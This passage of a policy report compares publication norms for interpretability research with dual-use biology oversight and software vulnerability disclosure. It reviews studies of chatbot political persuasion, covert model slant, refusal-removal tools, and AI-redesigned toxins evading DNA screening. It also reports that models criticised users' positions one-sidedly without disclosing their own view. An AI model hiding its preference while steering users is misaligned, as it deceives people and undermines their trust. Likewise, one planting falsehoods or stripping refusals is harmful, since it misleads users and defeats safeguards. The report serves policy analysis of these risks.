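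Participants divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the conversation, with no later follow-up. Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4, and his lead in votes rose from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The lead grew more than the average because Potter and colleagues counted each person as voting for the candidate they gave more points, so a small shift by an undecided person counted as a whole vote. Biden's average rose 1.5 to 2.3 points relative to the control group, depending on the model.

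Some Trump supporters noticed and complained about the slant, and a few liked Biden less afterward. Llama 3, the most pro-Biden model, raised Trump supporters' points for Biden by 0.8, while GPT-4, the least pro-Biden, raised them by 3.3. A subtle slant may therefore persuade opponents better than an obvious one, but the correlation across conversations was too weak to establish this.

A later experiment casts doubt on whether accidental slant has an effect. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had US voters discuss a policy issue with a model. Models instructed to argue one side moved attitudes by more than 10 percentage points compared with models given no instructions. Models without instructions had no detectable effect, and the result ruled out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful.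 The two studies could both be right, because Potter and colleagues asked about candidates rather than policies and used different comparisons. Still, the evidence that deliberate slant influences people is much firmer than the evidence that accidental slant does.

### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

Two large studies from December 2025 measured open persuasion. In one, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with no persuasive conversation. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people by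 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1.

Hackenburg and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that can run on a laptop, write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would persuade best. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 to 9 points, roughly level with GPT-4o. The method uses no interpretability research, so a norm for interpretability papers would not cover it. But the second model was trained on more than 56,000 persuasive conversations, which few propagandists have.

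In a *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025), the conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained after a month. A realistic estimate for the effect of political advertising is less than one percentage point.

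The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, while the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters by 1.51, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, and Scientific American reports larger effects there. The effect reached double digits in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Opinions about famous candidates are probably harder to change than opinions about an unfamiliar proposal. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, so there was no hidden bias for them to detect.

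AI can now also beat skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. This matters for marginal risk because hiring good human writers is no longer a full substitute for using a persuasive model.

### Whether persuasive models say more false things

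More persuasive models often, but not always, made more false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 per cent as accurate. The most effective prompt told models to supply plenty of facts and evidence. It made them 27 per cent more persuasive than a basic prompt did, but only 62 per cent of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate with this prompt, compared with 78 per cent with others. In the most persuasive combinations, 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent. Among models with the same fine-tuning, however, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

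The false claims look more like a by-product of the persuasion than its cause. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, it did not persuade people more, but this is a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, though, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. David Rand, an author of both studies, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." In Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in every country, although the researchers had instructed them to stick to facts.

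A propagandist may therefore gain little from a tool that makes a model lie, because a model that selects true facts persuades people just as well. But these studies measured opinions and candidate preferences, so they do not show how readily people would believe a specific falsehood edited into a model.

### Advice that hides a preference

*Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, November 2026) examined a subtler form of influence. It measured only what models write, using AI judges to score the replies, and involved no human participants.

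The researchers put 220 contested questions to six models. They first forced each model to choose a side, then gave it the same question from a user who leaned one way and asked for help thinking it through. The models criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46 per cent of replies when it conflicted with the side they had chosen, but in only 16 per cent when it matched. Of the replies that criticised the user's position, 85 per cent did not disclose that the model had a view.

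All six models argued either side almost equally well on request, so they would pass the usual tests of even-handedness, which cover arguments and not advice. The effect was weakest on public policy, where two of the models gave no verdict in about 88 per cent of replies.

Interpretability tools both detected and changed this behaviour. In a model that followed the user's political lean almost perfectly, a probe identified the model's own choice with 88 per cent accuracy, against a baseline of 53 per cent. Steering against the model's choice reversed the advice in two of the three open-weight models, those with 14 and 27 billion parameters, while steering in random directions at the same strength had little effect. But the steering direction represents agreement with the user's position, so a propagandist could not use it alone to make a model favour one party.

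Pradhan and colleagues want models to disclose when their own position shapes their advice, but do not expect disclosure to remove the influence. They cite a 2026 experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which warning people that a chatbot was sycophantic changed their opinion of it but did not reliably reduce its effect on them. This is consistent with what Fisher and colleagues found about people who noticed the bias. A label telling users that a model is slanted might therefore not protect them from its influence.

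### Outside the experiment

Participants in these experiments had to talk about politics with the chatbot they were given. Hackenburg and colleagues call voluntary engagement a critical bottleneck, because long, fact-filled conversations persuade best and few people may choose to have them. Users of a downloaded model may want help with code and never discuss politics. They also hear from friends, newspapers, rival campaigns and other chatbots, which can contradict the model.

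Repeated use could increase the effect, but a study with a single conversation and a check one month later cannot measure that increase. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that Fox News persuaded 3 to 8 per cent of its viewers to vote Republican after it launched in 1996. So a slanted source can change votes outside a laboratory, but Fox News had a large audience that watched repeatedly.

### The effect of audience size

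Potter and colleagues' figures allow a rough calculation:

change in lead = n × s × e × r

In the formula, n is the number of voters who use the model, s is the share who have a political conversation like the one in the experiment, e is the change in the lead per person, and r is the share of the effect that remains on polling day. Biden's lead grew by 3.9 percentage points, so e is 0.039, or 39 votes per 1,000 people. Potter and colleagues did not measure persistence, so the table uses one-third for r, the share that Lin and colleagues found remained after a month. It also makes the generous assumption that every user has the conversation (s = 1).

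| Voters using the model | Change in lead at once (votes) | Change after a month (votes) | Change after a month, as a share of 150 million votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,700 | 144 | 48 | 0.00003 |
| 100,000 | 3,900 | 1,300 | 0.0009 |
| 10 million | 390,000 | 130,000 | 0.09 |

The audience sizes are assumptions. The smallest is based on a count by the developer of the one-command tool for removing refusals, who reported 13 million downloads for some 3,500 models, or about 3,700 each. Downloads are not a count of voters, and a typical covertly slanted model could have far fewer users. The largest audience is modest for a major chatbot, since hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week. If only one user in ten discussed politics, every figure would fall by 90%.

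The effect on an election depends far more on the size of the audience than on the strength of the slant. Even if a better steering method tripled the effect per person, the smallest model would change the lead by about 144 votes after a month. That could decide a village council election if all the users lived in the village, but not a national election. A company that slanted its own popular chatbot could change many more votes, and it can already do so through training or instructions.

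Someone could also reach a large audience with a model that few people download. Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with the public, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. One operator with an altered model and thousands of social media accounts would belong in a lower row of the table, though a hidden prompt would work just as well as altering the model.

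### Comparison with a pathogen or a software exploit

| | Dangerous pathogen | Software exploit | Covertly slanted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | From person to person, with no further effort | To any unpatched system within the attacker's reach | Mostly one conversation at a time |
| Speed | Days to months | Often minutes to days | Probably months or years of use |
| Visible signs | Illness and death | Theft or disruption, though spying can stay hidden | Small average shifts in opinion |
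| Agreement that it is harmful | Almost universal | Wide | Disputed for slant, wider for concealment and falsehood |

The total harm from a slanted model grows roughly in proportion to its audience, because the slant spreads beyond the model's users only when they repeat what they read. A pathogen, by contrast, can cause a catastrophe from one release because each victim can infect others. A slanted model can still affect a close election, and the result is hard to reverse.

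Harm from slanted models is also hard to attribute. Potter and colleagues needed roughly 230 people per model and a control group to detect a shift of about two points. A real electorate has no control group, and no voter could tell whether the chatbot or something else had changed their mind. A lack of documented victims is therefore weaker evidence of safety for slanted models than for a pathogen.

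People also disagree about whether some of these effects are harmful. Changing minds with accurate information is a normal part of politics, and researchers have used models' ability to persuade to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, with effects that lasted more than two months. Because neutrality has no agreed definition, Aldahoul and colleagues measure a model's ideology instead of its bias. Some of Potter and colleagues' participants wanted a chatbot with opinions. Secretly altering a model is easier to condemn, because people who download it have not chosen its slant.

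Falsehoods about health or safety could do more serious harm to a small audience. If somebody edited a model to misstate a drug interaction, a single user could die, whatever the average effect on the other 3,699 users. This harm would be more like that from a faulty product than from a biased newspaper. Investigators might be able to trace it to the model if the user had saved the conversation.

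## Case histories from the oversight of dual-use biology

Reviewers of dual-use biology have delayed a few papers and changed some projects, but they have almost never kept a result from readers, even though a single release of an enhanced virus could start a pandemic.

Much of the modern debate goes back to 2001, when Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive for mice added a gene to the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed many mice, including immunised and genetically resistant ones. The scientists published the method, and security experts worried that it could help someone make smallpox deadlier (Rappert, 2014, *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*). In 2003 a group of 32 journal editors, most of them American, agreed to modify or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefit to society.

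### The H5N1 papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011 two groups of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, studied whether it could evolve to do so. Each group produced a mutated virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both groups. Fouchier announced his result at a conference that September, and the groups submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

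US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, what the journals should do. The board had no legal power over publication (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board wanted health officials to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, but did not want to show anyone how to make such a virus. Fouchier had already announced the finding, so redaction could keep only the method secret.

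Fouchier's group "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that the journals also agreed in principle, on the condition that the US government develop a mechanism for sharing the omitted details with authorised researchers.

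Nobody had built such a channel. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, both in the United States and in countries with H5N1 outbreaks, and settle the legal questions. Ken Berns, a member of the board, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and "no agency was willing to take it on."

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments and later extended it to a year. In February the World Health Organization held a meeting on the two studies, and 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication.

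The US government then asked the board to consider revised versions. The board met on 29 and 30 March, questioned the authors and received a classified briefing. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and airborne, so the papers did not enable misuse in the near term. New evidence from the field suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The majority also feared that withholding information would damage international cooperation against pandemics.

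The six dissenters thought Fouchier's revised paper was "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted that knowing the mutations would help surveillance much soon, because natural viruses might evolve differently and officials could not yet detect a dangerous strain in time.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year. According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, the journals had planned to publish redacted versions in March, so the dispute delayed the papers by only a few months. The researchers' voluntary pause had a larger effect, since it stopped the experiments for a year.

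The reversal is weak evidence that the details were safe to publish. If Berns is right, the board changed its advice partly because redaction was impractical. The board also expected that other findings would soon need restricted circulation and urged the government to build a secure way to share them.

The vote also shows how hard it is to judge whether a paper would help people misuse its findings. Eighteen experts with access to the data disagreed about what one manuscript would enable. Reviewers of an interpretability paper would have an easier task in one respect, because they could run the method on an open-weight model and measure the result, whereas nobody could ethically test whether the ferret virus spread between people.

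### Lists, risk plans and funding

The US government released a general policy on dual-use research in the same week as the board's reversal. A project received extra scrutiny if it used one of 15 listed pathogens or toxins and its researchers could reasonably anticipate one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. The funding agency then weighed the risks against the benefits and reviewed a plan for reducing the risks. If the plan was inadequate, the agency could refuse to fund the work. A companion policy in 2014 required universities and other institutions to conduct their own reviews.

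Funding gives the government leverage without a new law, but only over work it pays for or institutions that want its money. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) states that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research, apart from rules on possessing, using and transferring certain dangerous agents.

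In 2018 Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans reported in the journal *PLOS ONE* that they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA made to order. Critics feared that the paper would help someone rebuild smallpox. The US oversight system did not cover the work, because a company had funded it, the laboratory was in Canada, and horsepox was not on the US list. That left the journal to decide whether to publish, and its own dual-use committee approved the paper.

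US policy changed repeatedly after H5N1:

| Date | What triggered action | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | A listed agent and a listed effect | Required risk plans, then reviews by institutions |
| October 2014 | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more transmissible in mammals | Paused funding |
| December 2017 | Work expected to create a highly transmissible and virulent pathogen | Lifted the health department's pause and added a departmental review |
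| May 2024 | A wider range of agents and effects | Combined the earlier policies, with effect from May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" research | Suspended funding and ordered a new policy |
| July 2026 | Any biological agent, if the work could produce one of seven outcomes and serious harm to society | Banned funding for the most dangerous work and required review of borderline work |

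Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter rules, gave the 2024 policy an A minus for clarity in an article by Zimmer and Mueller (2024). COGR, an association of research universities, objected that the policy greatly expanded the work requiring review and placed substantial new burdens on researchers and administrators. The policy barely had time to operate, because an executive order called for its replacement in May 2025, the month it was due to take effect. Reason (2025) reported in September that the order's deadlines had passed without a replacement.

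The United States Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) finally appeared on 20 July 2026. It replaces the list of agents with a judgement about risk, and it works in several steps:

1. A scientist who wants federal money states in writing whether the project could produce any of the seven outcomes, which include resistance to treatment, a wider range of hosts and the revival of an extinct pathogen.
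2. If it could, the scientist and a review group at the institution, with at least five experts, make an initial assessment of risks and benefits.
3. If an agency is considering funding the project, they prepare a full assessment and a plan for keeping the work within the rules.
4. A single independent review body for the whole government makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable, and the agency decides.
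5. The institution checks the project at least once a year. If the work may have crossed into the banned category, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and their eligibility for more for up to five years. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declared that their work posed no such risk.

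The policy takes effect in stages. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, a deadline that fell in mid-November 2026, while another gives them 180 days, which end in January 2027. Institutions also have until January to set up their review groups. The May 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance and the review body is in place. After 19 August 2026, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the projects it had flagged as paused. Separate laws on dangerous agents and exports continue to apply.

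The rules contain little about publication. A risk plan can include warning a journal before submitting a paper, and a grant can require authors to limit what they share. Journals "could consider" stricter review, but the policy does not require it. It also does not create the secure channel that the board requested in 2012.

### How often review changed anything

Most of the figures below come from Rappert, and the last row comes from Epstein.

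| Reviewer | Period | Flagged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals of the American Society for Microbiology | After the 2003 agreement | 3 of 16,000 manuscripts | Extra security review |
| Nature Publishing Group | 2005 to 2008 | 28 of 74,000 biology submissions | None rejected on security grounds |
| Wellcome Trust, a research funder | 2009 to early 2014 | 2 applications | Both rejected on scientific merit |
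| US health department | 2018 to 2024 | 4 projects | 2 approved with changes, 1 funded in part, 1 refused |

The journals flagged roughly one manuscript in 5,300 and one in 2,600. *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) reports that the advisory board ruled on only two cases in its first ten years. In one of them, the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, the board quickly supported publication.

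Low numbers could mean that dangerous research is rare or that reviewers fail to recognise it. The health department's reviews suggest that the main weakness was in selecting projects for review. Only four projects reached the department, and all four were changed, cut or refused. In a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said that their institutions did work that might create enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of this work escaped review, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring. The figures also omit studies that scientists never proposed because they expected trouble.

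Blanket pauses have stopped far more research than case-by-case review has. The 2014 pause lasted more than three years for work funded by the health department. The 2025 suspension halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so critics doubt that research on it belonged in the highest-risk category. The suspension also affected some research on antibodies.

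Critics expect the new policy's wording to cause similar problems. The policy bans funding for work with a "substantial risk" of a dangerous outcome, but allows work that "could potentially" produce one if reviewers find that the ban doesn't cover it. It defines "could potentially" as a non-trivial likelihood but doesn't define "substantial risk". Lipsitch says implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology warns that shutting down such broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). According to the government's summary, the policy should not impede basic or applied research or its publication.

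### The Paraphrase Project

A more recent case achieved much of what the H5N1 board had wanted. Companies that make custom DNA check orders for sequences that encode dangerous proteins. In October 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft investigated whether AI could redesign a toxin so that it would pass these checks but might still work. They and the biochemist David Baker sent redesigned sequences for the poison ricin to four companies, and nearly all the sequences passed, according to The Tech (2025).

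The researchers first told people who could fix the problem. Their project grew to include DNA manufacturers, developers of screening software and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Together they tested the screening tools on thousands of redesigned sequences, then wrote and distributed software patches. A preprint in December 2024 described the process and results, and *Science* published the full study in October 2025. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the patches greatly improved detection of the redesigned proteins most likely to work.

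About two years passed between the first test and the *Science* paper, far longer than the 60 to 90 days' notice recommended for attacks on language technology. The delay gave defenders time to build and test a fix. By contrast, the H5N1 papers did not describe a flaw that a few companies could repair.

The published paper omits the most sensitive material. IBBIS holds that material under managed access, so researchers must apply to see it. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they intend to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides on each request. IBBIS sorts the data and software into tiers by hazard, and successful applicants sign an agreement that restricts further sharing. IBBIS can also release material once it becomes less dangerous.

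This arrangement solved the practical problem that defeated redaction in 2012, because the researchers found an organisation to run the scheme before they published. The scheme is only about a year old, so the patches are firmer evidence of success than the access rules. A committee can also approve a dishonest applicant or turn away a useful one.

The patches protect only part of the market. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) describes screening as uneven and mostly voluntary, and some companies do not screen at all. In eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues for safeguards in the AI design tools themselves. Drew Endy of Stanford thinks that attention to software flaws could distract from secret state weapons programmes.

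### Which conditions hold for interpretability

The H5N1 pause was possible because a few dozen researchers could commit most of a small, specialised field to it. Interpretability has no comparable group. Leading laboratories could agree to delay their own papers, but the agreement would not bind outsiders such as the developer of the one-command tool for removing refusals.

Someone who wanted to misuse the H5N1 papers would also have needed a virus, laboratory equipment and considerable skill, and each requirement gave the authorities another chance to intervene. A person who wants to steer a small open-weight model needs only the downloaded weights and a graphics processor. Publication could therefore matter more for interpretability, because the method may be the only thing a misuser lacks. However, withholding a method that is easy to reconstruct would not work for long. Hosting platforms,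 like DNA synthesis companies, can refuse to distribute a product, but the platforms cannot stop someone from making it privately.

NIH had funded both H5N1 groups, which gave the US government influence even over a laboratory in the Netherlands. AI companies and independent programmers do much of the interpretability research, so conditions on public grants would not cover a large part of it. Even in biology, the 2026 policy generally does not cover purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, until someone plans to make them.

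The risk of a pandemic can justify a three-month review or a five-year loss of funding. Either would be much harder to justify for covertly slanted models, because their harm depends mainly on how many people they reach. A method for planting false medical advice in a model without detection could deserve stricter treatment than one for shifting a model's tone on taxation.

Defining what a rule covers would be at least as troublesome as in biology. Epstein describes a 2021 Senate hearing at which Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded "gain-of-function" research in Wuhan and Anthony Fauci denied it. Paul meant any work that made a virus more dangerous, while Fauci meant work that required a special review. A rule about methods that make a model "biased" would lead to similar disputes, because people disagree about what neutrality is. It could also cover a large share of ordinary research,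 since scientists routinely steer models to check what a direction represents. A more workable trigger for the rule would be a result that reviewers can measure, such as a planted falsehood that the model maintains under follow-up questions and existing detectors miss.

The H5N1 board concluded that researchers should identify such problems early, before they have a manuscript ready to publish. Some researchers object that nobody can know an experiment's result in advance. Epstein replies that a review before the work begins has to rely on expectations. Interpretability researchers would need a second check once they had results, to catch surprises such as the political side effects of steering against hallucination.

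The Paraphrase Project is the closest precedent, but only for some papers. If hosting platforms used a detector for altered models and researchers found a way past it, the researchers could warn the platforms, which could improve the detector before the paper was published. A warning would help much less if the paper described a general steering method that works on models people have already downloaded.

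Managed access would likewise suit some artefacts better than others. It would achieve little for a steering vector that readers can compute themselves. A collection of covertly altered models that pass current tests would be a better candidate, because auditors could use it to improve their tests and a propagandist could use the models as they are. Whoever held the collection would have to decide which applicants to trust. The H5N1 board wanted to share details with people who had "a legitimate need to know". For altered models, that group should include small hosting platforms and journalists, who may have no research institution to vouch for them.

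## Case histories and data from software vulnerability disclosure

Researchers who study software security have enough cases for quantitative analysis, whereas biologists have argued over a handful of papers. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) draws on 176,384 flaws added to the official international list between January 2024 and October 2026. The usual way of handling such flaws is coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

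### From report to publication

A typical case runs as follows:

1. A finder, often an outside researcher, privately reports a flaw to the vendor, the company or project that maintains the software.
2. If the vendor does not answer, or the flaw affects many vendors, the finder can ask a coordinator for help. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, it tries to verify the report and contact the vendor, but may decline a valid case because the flaw is minor or its staff lack time.
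3. The vendor confirms the flaw, reserves an identifier for it in the international list, and works on a patch while a deadline runs.
4. The vendor releases the patch, and the vendor, finder or coordinator publishes the details. If the deadline passes without a patch, the finder or coordinator usually publishes anyway.
5. Users install the patch, which protects them only from then on.

Two international standards describe the vendor's role in vulnerability disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers investigating and fixing flaws. Neither sets a common deadline, so finders and coordinators set their own.

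The deadline is a compromise that followed a long dispute. Around 2000, many researchers practised full disclosure, posting flaws on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq before any patch existed, sometimes with working attack code. They argued that only publicity made vendors act, while their opponents replied that it left users defenceless. In October 2000, CERT/CC announced on Bugtraq that it would publish the flaws reported to it after 45 days, with or without a patch (CERT/CC, 2000). According to Government Technology, Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, objected that "the bad guys don't need 45 days" but conceded that CERT/CC could not satisfy both camps.

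CERT/CC still follows its 45-day rule because, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, people who find flaws and see no responsible way to publish them often publish on their own to coerce the vendor. CERT/CC shortens the period if attackers are already using the flaw, and lengthens it if a fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system.

### Deadlines in 2026

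AI is shortening disclosure deadlines. Project Zero, Google's security research team, used to give vendors 90 days to write a patch and users another 30 to install it before publishing the details of a flaw. In November, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the extra 30 days would end immediately and the 90 would shrink in stages. Attackers with AI are now more likely to find the same flaw during the notice period. They can also work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details after a patch does little to protect users. Project Zero chose to shorten the 90 days gradually because vendors warned that a sudden cut would expose users while companies were still learning to patch faster.

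Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also shortens the deadlines, but generally keeps a 30-day wait between a patch and full technical details.

| Who sets the rule | Normal notice period | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Shorter for flaws under attack, longer for hard changes |
| Project Zero | 90 days, then 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 | Flaws under attack or already public; rare exceptions for hardware |
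| Anthropic, for flaws its models find | 90 days; from January 2027, 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, or until a patch if sooner | 7 days for flaws under attack; 14 extra days for vendors making progress |

The exceptions for hardware are the most relevant to AI models. Project Zero made them for Spectre and Meltdown, processor design flaws that software updates could only partly offset.

A finder can also warn people about a flaw without publishing instructions for exploiting it. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero publicly names the affected product and the date the deadline expires, but withholds the technical details. The aim is to alert companies that build on the product and will have to pass the fix on to their own users.

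In the European Union, part of this practice is now law. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, a full notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available. They file these through the *Single Reporting Platform* run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the reports go to the authorities, not the public. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the duty to report continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, although the duty to handle flaws ends. A similar rule for open-weight models would require developers to report known abuse of versions they no longer support. The EU duty starts only when a manufacturer learns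 of an attack, so a researcher's finding in a laboratory would not trigger it.

### Whether publication speeds up patches and attacks

Vendors release patches sooner when flaws are made public. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosure raised the chance of a patch at any given moment nearly two and a half times. Vendors responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects released patches sooner than companies that kept their code private.

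The effect on attackers is harder to predict. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, explained why with a simple model of an attacker's profit:

profit = ρkn(1 − θ) − C₀ − ck

Here k is the number of attacks, n is the share of systems that contain the flaw, θ is the share that owners have patched, and ρ is the gain from a successful attack. C₀ is the cost of obtaining working attack code, and c is the cost of each attack. Publishing a flaw lowers C₀ and alerts more attackers, but also prompts users to protect themselves. A patch raises θ as users install it, but it can also lower C₀ because attackers can study what it changed.

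To see which effects prevail, the three researchers counted attacks on 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users. They tracked 328 flaws over nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Patched flaws attracted the most attacks on average. But once the researchers allowed for time, patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks, while patching a secret one caused a temporary spike. Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and fell quickly afterwards. Honeypots can't detect attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and the data are more than 20 years old.

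Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, analyzed a much larger dataset of 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detectors at 960 firms. They compared flaws that finders had published in full with flaws first disclosed to a limited group. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more targets, but the total number of attacks was about the same. Their summary in the LSE Business Review adds that the attacks also ended sooner, probably because defenders had put countermeasures in place faster. The harmful effect of full disclosure was greater in periods when many flaws came out at once and defenders were overloaded.

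Attackers exploit some software flaws far more often after disclosure. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) describes an earlier study of 18 flaws that attackers had secretly exploited for an average of 312 days. Once the flaws were public, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. These flaws are not typical, because attackers had already found them worth exploiting.

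All studies of timing rely on poor records. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy looked for dates for 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. They found a patch date for only 15.7 per cent and a vendor notification date for none. For 1,041 of the flaws, the supposed exploitation date was the day a catalogue added a batch of entries, sometimes years after the attacks began.

The newest evidence on giving defenders a head start comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Mosk compared these firms with Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Before the launch, attackers had exploited 1.4 per cent of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure, and that share fell by 0.9 percentage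 points relative to the Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws did not change relative to other large firms outside China.

So attacks did not surge along with disclosures, at least in the first months. But Anthropic had chosen the firms, and Mosk could see when vendors released patches, not when users installed them. It is also unclear whether repairs can keep pace with discovery. Anthropic reported that its partners found over 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimates imply only about 470 additional disclosures a month.

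### Published attack tools

An interpretability method is more like a published attack tool than a single software flaw. An owner can remove a flaw from a computer by installing a patch, but a published attack tool, such as a program for controlling other people's computers remotely, can work against many systems for years. Defenders can learn to recognise the tool, but they cannot withdraw it.

For *Advanced Pasta Threat* (2020), Paul Litvak of the security firm Intezer searched malware samples and security reports for traces of 129 open-source attack tools. Small-time criminals, sophisticated financial crime groups and government-backed hackers had all adopted some of them. The most popular were remote-control tools and code libraries for hiding a program inside another program's memory. Attackers rarely used open-source tools for stealing stored passwords, because underground forums sold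 better ones. They also tended to ignore tools that required deep understanding to use.

That pattern supports judging an interpretability release by its marginal risk. Prompting and fine-tuning mostly work at least as well as a steering vector, so many misusers may ignore it, as criminals ignored the password stealers. A packaged program that planted a stable falsehood with one command would have fewer substitutes. Litvak recorded which tools attackers used, but it is unclear how many of the attacks would have happened without them.

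Restricting access to a tool has had mixed results. The security firm Recorded Future found that about a quarter of the malware-control servers it detected in 2020 ran Cobalt Strike or Metasploit, both made for testing defences. Some presumably belonged to legitimate testers. Metasploit is free. Cobalt Strike's maker vets its customers, but criminals use pirated copies. Managed access to a collection of altered models could fail in the same way if a single copy leaked.

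Publishing attack code is also neither necessary nor sufficient for attacks. Mosk describes the two as only loosely linked, because much of the published code is never used in attacks and many attacks rely on unpublished code. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's records, only 36 per cent of exploited flaws had a dated example of public attack code, though gaps in the records may account for some of the rest.

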